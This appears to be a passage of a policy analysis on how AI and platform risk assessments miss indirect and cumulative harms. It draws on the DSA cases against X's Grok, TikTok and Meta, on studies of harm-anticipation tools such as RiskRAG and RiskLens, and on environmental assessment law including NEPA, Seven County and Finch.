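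On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X's deployment of Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out two questions. The first is whether X diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The second is whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment before deploying those functions, as the DSA requires for a feature with a critical impact on a platform's risks. The same day, the Commission extended an investigation of X opened in December 2023 to cover more of its recommender systems' risks.

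Because of the second question, the Grok case is the only one of these that directly concerns a pre-deployment assessment. The Commission has not said whether X produced one, and the investigation was still open in early December.

Vergnolle, who summarises a forthcoming study of the case, found that none of X's three published annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. X might have had a legal reason for this, since Grok could count as a separate service. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system", and that X should have assessed it in either case.

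Because of this scope failure, X had no occasion in those reports to ask what people might do with Grok. Vergnolle found a second, less obvious gap in scope. X interpreted the "protection of minors" mostly as checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which does nothing to protect a child who has never used X but whose photo somebody else uploads.

X did assess child sexual abuse material in general. In one report it called this a "highly adversarial area" but said its controls managed the risk, and it classified the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle considers this a serious underestimate. The rating reflected the assessment's limited scope, which left out Grok, a tool that could produce new images on request.

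If Vergnolle is right, X might have launched the feature whatever an assessment found, which would have been a response failure. She argues that the company deliberately removed the safeguards or left them out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Some of her evidence comes from allegations in lawsuits, which no court had yet tested, and she does not quote a reply from X.

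| Case | Status in early December 2026 | Did the company's reports name the effect? | Best-fitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, compulsive use | Preliminary finding, 6 February | Yes, as extended use | Estimation |
| TikTok, repeated recommendations | Preliminary finding, 6 November | Yes, as "Concentrated Content" | Estimation |
| Meta, scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, 3 December | Yes, in four annual reports | Response, and partly estimation |
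| X, altered images by Grok | Under investigation since 26 January | No, the reports did not mention Grok | Scope |

None of the four cases clearly shows a company failing to identify an effect. This is some evidence against Sandvig's worry that many harms are unforeseeable, since in three cases the company had written the effect down. But it isn't strong evidence about assessments done before launch, because TikTok and Meta had watched people use their services for years, and an effect is much easier to identify once it has occurred. Regulators also have little reason to pursue a company for missing something nobody could have expected.

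### Whether vague duties are to blame

One explanation for these results is that the law requires platforms to assess risks without specifying how. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) call the task "methodologically underspecified" in *Click, Branch, Audit*. In their reading, the DSA leaves open how to assess effects on fundamental rights, which rights to prioritise and which indicators to use.

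A company that can choose its own assessment method can choose a convenient one without breaking any explicit rule. TikTok could give a whole group of risks one rating, and X could decide whether Grok belonged in its report. One would expect this from Selbst's argument that firms translate social harms into their own terms. If the law had named minors' use at night as an indicator, TikTok could hardly have left it out. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to clarify which integrated systems a platform must include.

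The argument is less convincing for Meta, because scam advertisements are a familiar problem and Meta didn't need a better definition to find them. Four years is a long time to leave basic safeguards incomplete, even if the law is vague about how much a platform must do, since companies and regulators can disagree about what is "reasonable" or "proportionate".

Vague duties also help the regulator. The Commission could challenge the repetition of lawful videos because the DSA covers well-being in general, and it can ask about Grok because the duty isn't limited to features that existed when legislators wrote it in 2022. A fixed list of risks written that year might well have omitted a chatbot that edits users' photos. But this flexibility causes delay, and a platform can keep its own interpretation until a case is over. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and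 took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues propose a middle course, a decision tree that leads assessors through the same steps on every platform. Assessors divide the platform into subsystems, identify whom each could affect, and record how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Listing the subsystems might have made it harder for X to leave out Grok, and separate records would expose the kind of grouping TikTok used. The researchers developed the method in three workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users. They have not shown that it helps a platform find more harms, and a company that wanted to avoid a subject could still answer the questions badly.

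Another option is to replace some assessments with rules. According to Martin, the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from choosing content for children based solely on engagement, such as how long they watch. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December, applies the same approach to the kind of images Grok produced. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing law. Prohibitions spare the regulator from having to prove that a company's assessment was inadequate, but legislators can only write them for harms they already know about.

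## Experiments on whether people and tools can anticipate harms

TikTok and Meta had years of observations of their users, but someone assessing a new system has no such record. Experiments come closer to that situation because researchers can describe an unfamiliar product to people, ask what might go wrong, and test whether a template, method or piece of software helps them think of more harms. The results are mainly evidence about identification failure. Participants don't have to decide whether to launch anything, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would have changed a decision.

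### A classroom test of three templates

Johnson and Heidari ran their experiment in March 2023, during one 80-minute online session of a university course on AI ethics. They put 38 students into teams of three or four, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Every team worked for an imaginary company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams had a general-purpose version that users could customize, and the other half had a version that would conduct first interviews with job candidates. Each team filled in an impact assessment template from Canada, Microsoft or the US Chief Information Officers Council.

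The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

Some of the new concerns were about indirect effects. Before the exercise, no student listed effects on wider society or on people who would never use the product among their top three issues. Afterwards several did, giving examples such as job displacement and the "economic effects of automation".

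Other new concerns came directly from the forms. Five students listed stereotyping, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which has a question about it. No team had more than four members, so the five came from at least two teams, and one persuasive teammate can't account for all of them. Several students who had used the US template worried about children, and it was the only template with a question about under-18s.

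Students gave their most interesting answers about the hiring screener before anyone had opened a template. One wrote that the interviewing product might create "more opportunities for the candidate to cheat", and another that candidates could game it with "relevant but uninformative key words". These students thought of a second-order effect that the Treasury Board Secretariat's staff did not discuss on the Knockri form. The effect therefore doesn't seem especially hard to think of, and a form that asked about it would probably get an answer. But none of the concerns that Johnson and Heidari quote includes the third-order effect, in which employers stop trusting what candidates tell them.

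All three templates worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot. One student wrote that each industry could have "all sorts of different issues" that the form could not capture. Canada's template drew the most complaints of this kind, probably because it has a section on the system's particular use. This supports the argument that the makers of base models are badly placed to assess every application.

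The evidence is preliminary, as Johnson and Heidari say. The students had no professional experience of hiring and weren't working in a real company, and the sample was so small that the researchers ran no significance tests. No comparison group discussed the product for the same length of time without a template, so some of the change may have come from talking to classmates. But it is harder to explain through discussion alone why students' new concerns matched their own forms.

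### Consequences in rings

A template's questions cover effects that its drafters had in mind, whereas participants in a futures wheel, a brainstorming method from strategic foresight, supply the chain of effects themselves. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes the method. A team writes a trend in the middle of a canvas and asks, "If this trend occurs, what happens next?" The team places the answers that everyone agrees are plausible in a ring around the trend. It then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, then a third.

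If "AI screeners become common" is in the middle, the first ring might include "some good applicants lose out", the second "applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the machine", and the third "employers stop trusting written applications". Each ring is one step further from the centre, so the rings only roughly match first-, second- and third-order effects.

Govers and colleagues told their teams to assume that the product would become mainstream, which brings cumulative effects into scope. A team that has to imagine a hiring screener at every employer, for example, has to consider effects on the labour market that one employer's screener wouldn't have.

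The rule that everyone must agree is more doubtful. It keeps out silly ideas, but it could also exclude a harm that only one team member recognises, perhaps because only she has been unemployed for a long time.

Some evidence suggests that the wheel helps. In workshops on a chatbot companion, Govers and colleagues compared it with free-form brainstorming and with empathy mapping, in which a team imagines what a particular person would see, think and feel about a product. They report that the wheel and empathy mapping had a clear advantage over brainstorming, which they dropped from their later workshops. But this comparison involved only six teams, two for each method.

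In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) used the wheel with 40 young people, most of them frequent chatbot users from non-Western backgrounds. Five of the 11 teams started from a list of risks that AI practitioners had drawn up in earlier workshops. These teams added an average of 5.2 risks in each of the three rings, so two-thirds of the risks they added were in the outer two.

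The wheel's main advantage over an ordinary list is therefore that it prompts people to name later consequences, which they can do without special expertise. But it has no step for judging how likely each link is, so the same procedure could have produced Coates's chain from television to divorce.

### Stories from people outside the company

In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) argue that most assessments rely on published research, company reports or expert judgement, and that experts can overlook harms outside their own experience. They propose asking a much wider range of people, including ordinary users and members of marginalised groups, to write short stories about the technology's future. Participants first read about what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing. Researchers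 then identify the impacts in each story. With enough stories, they can count the impacts and compare them across groups of writers.

In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), the same three researchers asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers to each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment five years in the future.

Stories are likely to bring out indirect effects because their characters have to do things, so the writer must describe how people react to a system as well as what it produces. A job seeker who writes about paying a coach to beat a hiring screener has described a second-order effect without needing the term, whereas an expert's list of harms can easily stop at "unfair rejection".

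Kieslich and colleagues don't base this argument on a comparison with an expert list, so it is unclear how many harms the method would add. They also acknowledge several drawbacks. Large surveys are expensive, the stories take time to analyse, and the results don't fit the standard metrics that industry prefers. Some of the people most at risk may be unable or unwilling to take part. The stories also tend to focus on whatever the instructions mention, the same problem Johnson and Heidari found with templates.

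How researchers combine the answers also affects which harms they find. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method in which crowd workers and a language model read short scenarios and each choose up to two harms from a fixed list. The method keeps the harms that at least half of them choose or, if there is no clear majority, the most popular ones. This is quick and reduces noise, but it would usually discard a harm that one person in ten noticed. A company looking for indirect effects would do better to keep the unusual answers and investigate them.

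### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built software that takes a description of an AI product and suggests what could go wrong. Two early examples are AHA! (Buçinca et al., 2023) and Farsight (Wang et al., 2024). According to *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could harm different groups of people. While a developer is building a prototype, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

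*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) relies more on warnings that other people have already written. It was built from the distinct risk sections on Hugging Face's model cards and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Given a model, it finds the models with the most similar descriptions and collects the risks on their cards, along with related incidents. GPT-4o then turns these into short statements, drops those that don't apply, and connects each of the rest to a likely use.

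Rao and colleagues first tested whether RiskRAG could reproduce the risks listed on popular model cards. When it drew on the ten most similar models, it found 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything on the card. The researchers judged most of the unmatched suggestions for ten popular models relevant, so the low figure may partly reflect incomplete cards. The larger problem is that developers rarely mention indirect harms, so a tool could score well on this test without suggesting any.

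They then asked 50 developers to imagine using a model in hiring, for instance to filter CVs, and to write to their manager for approval. The developers saw both RiskRAG's report and the original card, and 74% preferred the report. They gave it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the card.

In a final study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media task, once with ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG's reports. Three of the researchers counted the risks in the participants' explanations. Developers and designers named significantly more with RiskRAG, while the improvement among media professionals was not significant. Participants could take these risks directly from the report, so the result shows that they read and used a better list, which is valuable, but it isn't evidence that they could foresee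 risks the report left out.

RiskLens looks for past incidents that might happen again with a new product. It compares products and incidents by features such as the technology, the field of use and the type of user, and by the wording of their descriptions. Tang and colleagues tested it against a simpler tool that compared only the wording. RiskLens's choice of incident won 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%.

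GPT-4o judged those comparisons and had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 86% of them. They also had 21 people with AI experience write a risk assessment plan and revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. But they were rating their own work and there was no control group, so an hour or two of thinking about risks might have raised the ratings as much without RiskLens.

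Tools that learn from incidents also share the databases' main gap, slow harms, which rarely make the news. RiskLens's data show that this gap is hard to correct. One participant wanted to see how a failure spreads until it does damage, and Tang and colleagues added a feature for whether a harm spreads widely or stays contained. But a match on that feature had no detectable effect on which incidents the retrained tool recommended.

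### Whether AI help produces more indirect harms

Govers and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of teams with and without AI help. They held ten workshops with 54 company staff, researchers and students. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams could ask a tool based on GPT-4.1 for hints, related incidents or further ideas.

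| | Chatbot, no AI help | Chatbot, AI help | Kidney system, no AI help | Kidney system, AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| **Total** | **163** | **242** | **98** | **138** |

The total number of ideas rose by 48% for the chatbot and 41% for the kidney system (Govers and colleagues give 22% for the latter, which doesn't match their own counts). But the number of risks rose by only 20% and 10%, because most of the additional ideas were benefits or mitigations. With two or three teams on each side, one unusually productive team could account for the whole difference in risks.

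Five outside raters, who worked in law or AI engineering, scored every idea. They rated the chatbot risks from teams with AI help as more plausible, likely and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the risks from teams with AI help differed significantly only in being more specific to the product. Govers and colleagues suggest that a team needs some knowledge of a subject to make good use of the tool's suggestions.

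They also noticed that people thought of more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI's were mostly about the model's capabilities. This was their impression from reading the ideas rather than counting them, but it is a reason not to leave second- and third-order effects to the software. Participants used the tool mainly when they were stuck or short of time, and one said that under pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

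The results from Zhou and colleagues are more encouraging. Their software starts with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and prompts a language model to name others who could affect the product or be affected by it. It repeats this for each new role, which adds people such as parents and pharmacists. The model then plays all these roles, passing risks from one to another, and the software prioritizes risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups.

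Six of the 11 teams in the futures wheel experiment started from this software's list instead of the practitioners' list, which was the same length.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Software's list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| **Total** | **15.6** | **21.1** |

The increase was entirely in the outer rings. Teams with the software's list also named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms, 5.6 compared with 2.4. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no statistical test with these results, and a comparison of six teams with five is easily affected by chance. They also had no one rate the quality of what the teams wrote.

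These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Govers and colleagues. In both studies, people did most of the thinking about later consequences. The results may differ because a list written with parents and pharmacists in mind gives people better starting points than an assistant that mostly suggests technical faults.

The claim that the software finds novel risks is weaker. Of the 244 risks from the practitioners' workshops, 108 matched something that one of the automated methods had produced. Zhou and colleagues based the software's scores on those 108, so the scores could not reflect any harm that no practitioner had thought of. One of the risks with the top novelty score, that users might rely too heavily on a chatbot companion, was already in the literature, as the researchers acknowledge.

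Current models might do considerably better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were well behind the best available by late 2026. A stronger model could probably follow a chain of consequences further and make fewer generic suggestions. Tests from more research groups would also help, since Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-authored the studies by Govers, Zhou and Rao and their colleagues.

### Longer lists and more accurate ones

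A longer list of possible harms may catch more of those that occur but also raise more false alarms, so it is not necessarily better. Suppose a product will eventually lead to ten harms. One team lists 20 possible harms, of which five occur, and another lists 40, of which seven occur. The second team misses three harms, while the first misses five, but 25% of the first team's warnings are correct, compared with 17.5% of the second's. The longer list is preferable if false alarms take little effort to investigate, but the shorter one may be preferable if a company can only look into a few warnings.

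None of these studies could make that calculation, because none checked its lists of harms against what later happened. They counted the harms, asked people for their opinions, or compared the harms with what developers had already written.

Rating harms by plausibility is a reasonable way to remove nonsense, but it can give low scores to the predictions an assessment needs most. If everybody considers a harm plausible, an assessor would probably have listed it anyway. If someone had predicted in 2022 that a cover-letter tool would make employers distrust letters written without it, a rater might well have scored it low.

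Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o again judged whether a past incident seemed relevant to a new product, and RiskLens won 85% of comparisons with the simpler tool. The test did not examine whether the new products went on to cause similar harm, so it did not measure how well RiskLens predicts harm.

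Researchers could use the same kind of data to properly test whether a tool can anticipate harms. They could give it only the information available before a product's launch, store its list of predicted harms, and compare the list with incidents and user studies from the next two years. They would need to look for harms that news reports miss. They would also need to include products with no known harms to count false alarms.

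In the classroom study, Johnson and Heidari's students predicted in March 2023 that candidates would adapt to an AI interviewer. Experiments on self-presentation by Goergen and colleagues later supported a milder version of this prediction. This is an informal check, but it shows that people can identify a second-order effect before there is much evidence for it. It doesn't show how often they can, because it is easy to pick out a correct guess afterwards and forget the others.

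### Guessing how widely a system will spread

Even with a complete list of effects, an assessor would still have to estimate how large each one will be, which often depends on how many people adopt the technology. Forecasting records are useful evidence of how well people make such estimates because they contain predictions written down in advance that can be scored.

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, have underestimated how fast AI models would improve on difficult tests. Test scores don't measure adoption, but if even superforecasters misjudged the technology's progress, an assessor with less practice could easily misjudge how widely a product will spread.

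A modest error in predicting adoption can produce a large error in predicting a cumulative effect. Suppose an assessor expects 20% of employers to use a particular screener, and 50% end up using it. If employers choose independently, the chance that someone who applies to three employers faces that screener every time rises from 0.8% (0.2³) to 12.5% (0.5³). The assessor has underestimated adoption by a factor of 2.5, but this chance by a factor of almost 16.

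Forecasts for the whole industry are also of little use for predicting how one product will do. The market for AI can double while nobody buys a particular screener, so assessors should not simply raise all their estimates. Assessors have a harder task than people in forecasting tournaments in one respect, because they have to think of an effect before estimating its size, while tournament forecasters are given the questions.

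An assessor could describe what would happen at several levels of use instead of relying on a single forecast. A screening vendor might write that coached answers are likely to be a minor problem with ten clients and a serious one with 500, and commit to a new assessment when it signs its hundredth client. The vendor would then need to count its clients, which is much easier than predicting how many it will have.

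## How environmental assessment handles indirect and cumulative effects

A vendor that reassesses its screener at its hundredth client would count only its own sales. Environmental assessors have often been required to add a project's effects to those of other people's projects. Over about half a century, they have developed definitions and methods for this that AI assessment mostly lacks.

Environmental assessment was one of the five models that Data & Society compared. It appeals to people who want to govern AI because a government can require an assessment without first agreeing on a limit for every possible harm, which suits a technology with uncertain effects. The assessor also has to compare alternatives and let outsiders read the result.

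The law usually does not dictate the final decision. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not require any particular outcome, according to *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on the Act. The UK Supreme Court explains in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council and others* (2024) that a British planning authority may likewise approve a project it expects to do significant harm, provided it has reached a reasoned conclusion about the harm and taken it into account. These laws therefore target failures of scope, identification and estimation, but generally permit response failures.

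### Direct, indirect and cumulative

The Council issued binding definitions in 1978. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010) reprints them:

- Direct effects are those that an action causes "at the same time and place".
- Indirect effects are those it causes "later in time or farther removed in distance", as long as they are "still reasonably foreseeable".
- A cumulative impact is what results from the action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries those out.

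If a government builds a motorway, felling trees along the route is a direct effect. The shops and houses that developers later build near the junctions are an indirect effect, of a kind the regulations call "growth inducing". The combined loss of woodland to this motorway, two older ones and a planned airport is a cumulative effect.

Environmental law distinguishes indirect effects from direct ones by time and distance, while an effect is second-order only if it comes about through someone's response. Pollution that drifts fifty miles down a river is legally indirect but not second-order, because nobody has responded to anything. Shops that open near a new road junction are both, because their owners are responding to the junction.

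The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment requires assessors to identify, describe and assess a project's likely "direct and indirect significant effects". Walker and Johnston (1999) found no agreed definitions of indirect and cumulative impacts and wrote their own in *Guidelines for the Assessment of Indirect and Cumulative Impacts*, funded by the European Commission. They describe indirect impacts as ones that often arise away from the project or through a complex pathway, and note that these are sometimes called "second or third level impacts". They also define impact interactions, in which one impact reacts with another.

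Two other parts of the 1978 regulations would be useful in an AI assessment template. Agencies could not make an action look insignificant by "breaking it down into small component parts". A developer does this if it reviews twenty small updates to a model and never the overall change. Agencies also had to consider whether an action might set a precedent, which is close to a third-order effect because it changes how an institution decides future cases.

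But economic and social effects did not by themselves require an agency to prepare an impact statement. The agency had to discuss them only if it was already preparing a statement and they were connected with physical effects. Most of the indirect harms of a hiring screener are economic or social, so the regulations would not have covered them even if the software had needed federal approval.

### Five projects on one river

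The *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), a manual for the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, describes the usual method for assessing cumulative effects. Suppose a company wants to build a bottling plant that takes water from a river.

The assessor starts by choosing a "valued ecosystem component", Hegmann and colleagues' term for any part of the environment that the developer, the public, scientists or the government considers important. In this example, it is the river's trout.

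She then sets boundaries in space and time around the trout rather than the plant. The study area might be the whole river, even though the plant occupies one field beside it, and the period might run from before anyone took water to twenty years from now. If she also studied a rare bird, she could use a different area for it.

Next she lists the other projects that affect the trout. Hegmann and colleagues would have her include every approved project in the area. She should also include announced or otherwise reasonably foreseeable projects if they may affect the trout and she knows enough about them. An irrigation scheme, a town's water supply and a paper mill already draw on this river, and a quarry has permission to do so.

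She then traces the pathways from each project to the fish. Less water in summer means warmer water, and fewer young trout survive in it. US courts have treated such links as part of an assessment. The Council on Environmental Quality (2022) cites a Supreme Court case about a dam, in which the relevant indirect effects included downstream changes in water temperature that could reduce a species' survival. Pathways can also involve human behavior. Hegmann and colleagues count hunting along a mine's access road as an "activity" that an assessor should consider, and anglers might use the quarry's road in the same way.

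Finally, she adds up the effects and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the river naturally carries 10 cubic metres a second in late summer and the trout need at least 7.

| Project | Status | Water taken (m³/s) | Flow if it were the only project | Flow after this project and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation scheme | Operating | 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Town supply | Operating | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
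| Paper mill | Operating | 0.7 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Quarry | Approved | 0.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Bottling plant | Proposed | 0.9 | 9.1 | **6.5** |

Each project easily passes assessment on its own. The bottling company could truthfully report that its plant takes only 9% of the natural flow and leaves far more than the trout need. But the five projects together take 35%, which leaves too little for the trout.

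The result depends heavily on the threshold. If trout in warmer water needed 7.5 cubic metres a second instead of 7, the river's flow would be too low as soon as the quarry opened, and the bottling plant would worsen the shortfall. Hegmann and colleagues admit that many of the goals in the academic literature are unattainable because data are lacking and ecosystems are poorly understood.

The assessor must also recommend mitigation. Together, the projects need to cut their water use by 0.5 cubic metres a second. The bottling plant could make the whole cut by reducing its own use from 0.9 to 0.4, or all five projects could cut their use by a seventh. The second option seems fairer, but the bottling company can't order a paper mill to use less water. Hegmann and colleagues acknowledge that mitigation may have to cover a whole region and involve other parties.

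In principle, the same steps would work for a hiring screener. The valued component might be people's access to clerical jobs, and the boundary might be one city's labour market over five years. The other projects might be the screeners that other employers use. The assessor would then estimate how many applicants get turned away everywhere they apply.

An assessor studying hiring software would soon have trouble getting data, because an employer can keep its choice of software private, whereas a paper mill can't hide a pipe in a river. Setting a threshold would be harder still, because although biologists can estimate how much water a trout needs, nobody has agreed on how many people could acceptably be rejected by every employer. Hegmann and colleagues point out that most of the available methods and examples concern the physical environment, although they add that socio-economic assessments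 often take a regional view anyway.

Walker and Johnston compare eight techniques for this work, and their comments apply to AI assessments too. Checklists are systematic, but they can let an assessor overlook important effects and don't show what causes what. The same is true of most AI templates. Network analysis makes the mechanism explicit by drawing the links between causes and effects. But it has no scale of time or distance, and its diagrams can become too complex, which is also a weakness of the futures wheel. Carrying-capacity analysis, the technique in the river example, deals directly with accumulation, but only where someone can establish a threshold.

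### Assessing the plan or the region

Even a perfect assessment of the bottling plant would come only after four other projects had used most of the spare water. Assessors call this gradual loss "nibbling", and they try to address it by assessing something larger than a single project.

A regional assessment examines the possible effects of many future activities on an area, often before any of them begins. A strategic assessment examines a policy, plan or programme. On the river, a water authority could work out that users can safely take 3 cubic metres a second in total and divide that amount into shares before anyone applies. The bottling company would then only have to show that its plant would take no more than its share, which is much easier than working out how five projects interact.

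The 1978 regulations linked the two levels through "tiering". An agency could write a broad statement about a national programme, then narrower ones about a river basin and a particular site that referred back to the broader analysis instead of repeating it. This saves work and leaves each question to the people best able to answer it, with the developer studying its own site and the government studying the combined effects.

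The approach needs an authority responsible for the whole area, and there may not be one. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmentalists wanted a single impact statement on coal development across the northern Great Plains. The US Supreme Court said that agencies should consider pending proposals together when their effects would combine, a principle that the Council on Environmental Quality still relied on in 2022. But the Court didn't require the regional statement, because the government had no regional plan. A duty to assess plans can therefore fail to cover harm that builds up unplanned.

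Hiring software spreads in that way. Thousands of employers buy it separately, and no public body has a plan for how much of the labour market it should screen. But a regional study doesn't strictly need a plan. Hegmann and colleagues note that a single project, often the first in an area, can prompt a regional study if it raises concern about what will follow. A regulator could likewise treat the first large screening contract in an occupation as a reason to begin such a study.

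Regional studies would be harder to time for AI systems than for rivers, because they have to predict which projects are coming. A study of coal mines can base its predictions on geology and on applications that take years, but software can reach hundreds of employers between one study and the next.

### What happened to the US definitions

The 1978 definitions lasted for more than forty years, and the US government has changed them three times since.

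| | Indirect effects | Cumulative effects | Limit on the causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 regulations | Included by name | Included by name | Effects must be reasonably foreseeable |
| 2020 regulations | Category deleted, though later or distant effects "may" count | Definition repealed | Effects must also have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the project |
| 2022 regulations | Restored | Restored | Effects must be reasonably foreseeable |
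| Since April 2025 | No government-wide definition | No government-wide definition | Courts decide, with deference to agencies |

Under the 2020 version, agencies were generally supposed to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or "the product of a lengthy causal chain". The change may have been smaller in practice than it seemed. The officials who wrote it said that agencies could still consider cumulative effects, and the text was inconsistent about distant ones. The Council cited this confusion as one reason for restoring the old categories in 2022.

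On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked a 1977 order by President Carter that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to write regulations. The Council decided that without this order it might have no power to bind other agencies. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew every version of the Council's rules, effective 11 April, and the Council made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Because the Council based its argument on its own legal authority, it did not need to show that studying indirect effects was a waste of time.

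Agencies still have to follow the Act and their own procedures, many of which were decades old when the Council withdrew its rules, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. More than a dozen agencies issued new procedures in mid-2025, so the treatment of cumulative effects can now vary by agency. States also have their own laws. California's transport department (Caltrans) has kept its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online because it can still help with assessments under state law.

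Agencies can exempt whole categories of minor projects from detailed review. The 1978 regulations allowed this only for categories whose projects had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The definition now in the Act, as the Council on Environmental Quality summarises it, refers to categories that normally have no significant effect and doesn't mention cumulative effects. This change bears on the small-share problem because small exempt projects are the ones whose combined effects an agency is most likely to miss.

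In early December 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would further change federal environmental review, and sent it to the President (The White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026; Canary Media, *Major energy permitting reform bill clears Congress*). *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reported in November that a federal grant or loan would no longer be enough to trigger a full review, and that opponents would have 150 days to sue. A critical memo on the October text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), argued that the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA, partly because state or tribal reviews of any quality could replace federal ones. The provisions that Jones and Bookbinder describe mostly affect which projects need a review and who can challenge it, not which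 effects a review must cover.

### An oil railway and an oil well

Two recent judgments about oil reached nearly opposite conclusions on how far an assessment should follow a chain of effects.

The American case concerned the Uinta Basin Railway, a planned line to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had ruled that the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, should have examined the extra drilling and refining the line would lead to. On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that the Board did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

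The judgment does not rule out all indirect effects. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the railway's own effects can count even if they occur far away or years later. If the line polluted a river a hundred miles downstream, for example, the Board might have to assess that. But the Board does not have to assess the effects of a separate project, even if that project is foreseeable and would not happen without the railway.

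The justices agreed on the result but not on how broad the ruling should be. Three would have ruled only that agencies need not assess effects they can't control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen*. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion also told lower courts to defer much more to agencies. He complained that reviews had made projects slower and more expensive, and that a "legislative acorn" had become a "judicial oak", SCOTUSblog reported. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, expects the judgment to matter most for infrastructure. Agencies that manage public land can rely on it less, because they control much of what happens there afterwards.

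The British case, *Finch*, concerned a plan to produce oil from six wells in Surrey over twenty years. The developer assessed the greenhouse gases that would escape from the site but not those from burning the oil elsewhere, and the county council accepted this. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the council's approval was unlawful. Everyone agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, and an established method could estimate the emissions. The majority therefore concluded that the emissions could only reasonably be treated as effects of the project.

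The judges also considered a steelworks. Manufacturers can turn its steel into many things, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that nobody can estimate the emissions from the cars and aircraft that eventually contain it. Oil, by contrast, will predictably be burned, even though it has to be refined first.

Lord Sales, who dissented, thought that emissions from burning the oil were not effects "of the project" in the ordinary sense. He also objected that national governments deal with such emissions through policy, and that a local council should not in effect take over that role. According to Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court requires assessment of downstream environmental effects*, the majority and the dissent disagreed on almost every element of the argument. The majority's view remains the law unless the court departs from it or new legislation replaces it.

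### How far an assessment should reach

The main argument for limiting how far an assessment must look is that an agency should only have to study effects it has the power to prevent. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a US agency was writing safety rules for Mexican trucks, which the President intended to let into the country. The agency had no power to turn away trucks that met the rules. The Supreme Court held that it didn't have to study the effects of their entry, because it could not lawfully have acted on the findings. Supporters of limits add that speculative analysis takes time and money and gives opponents more grounds to sue.

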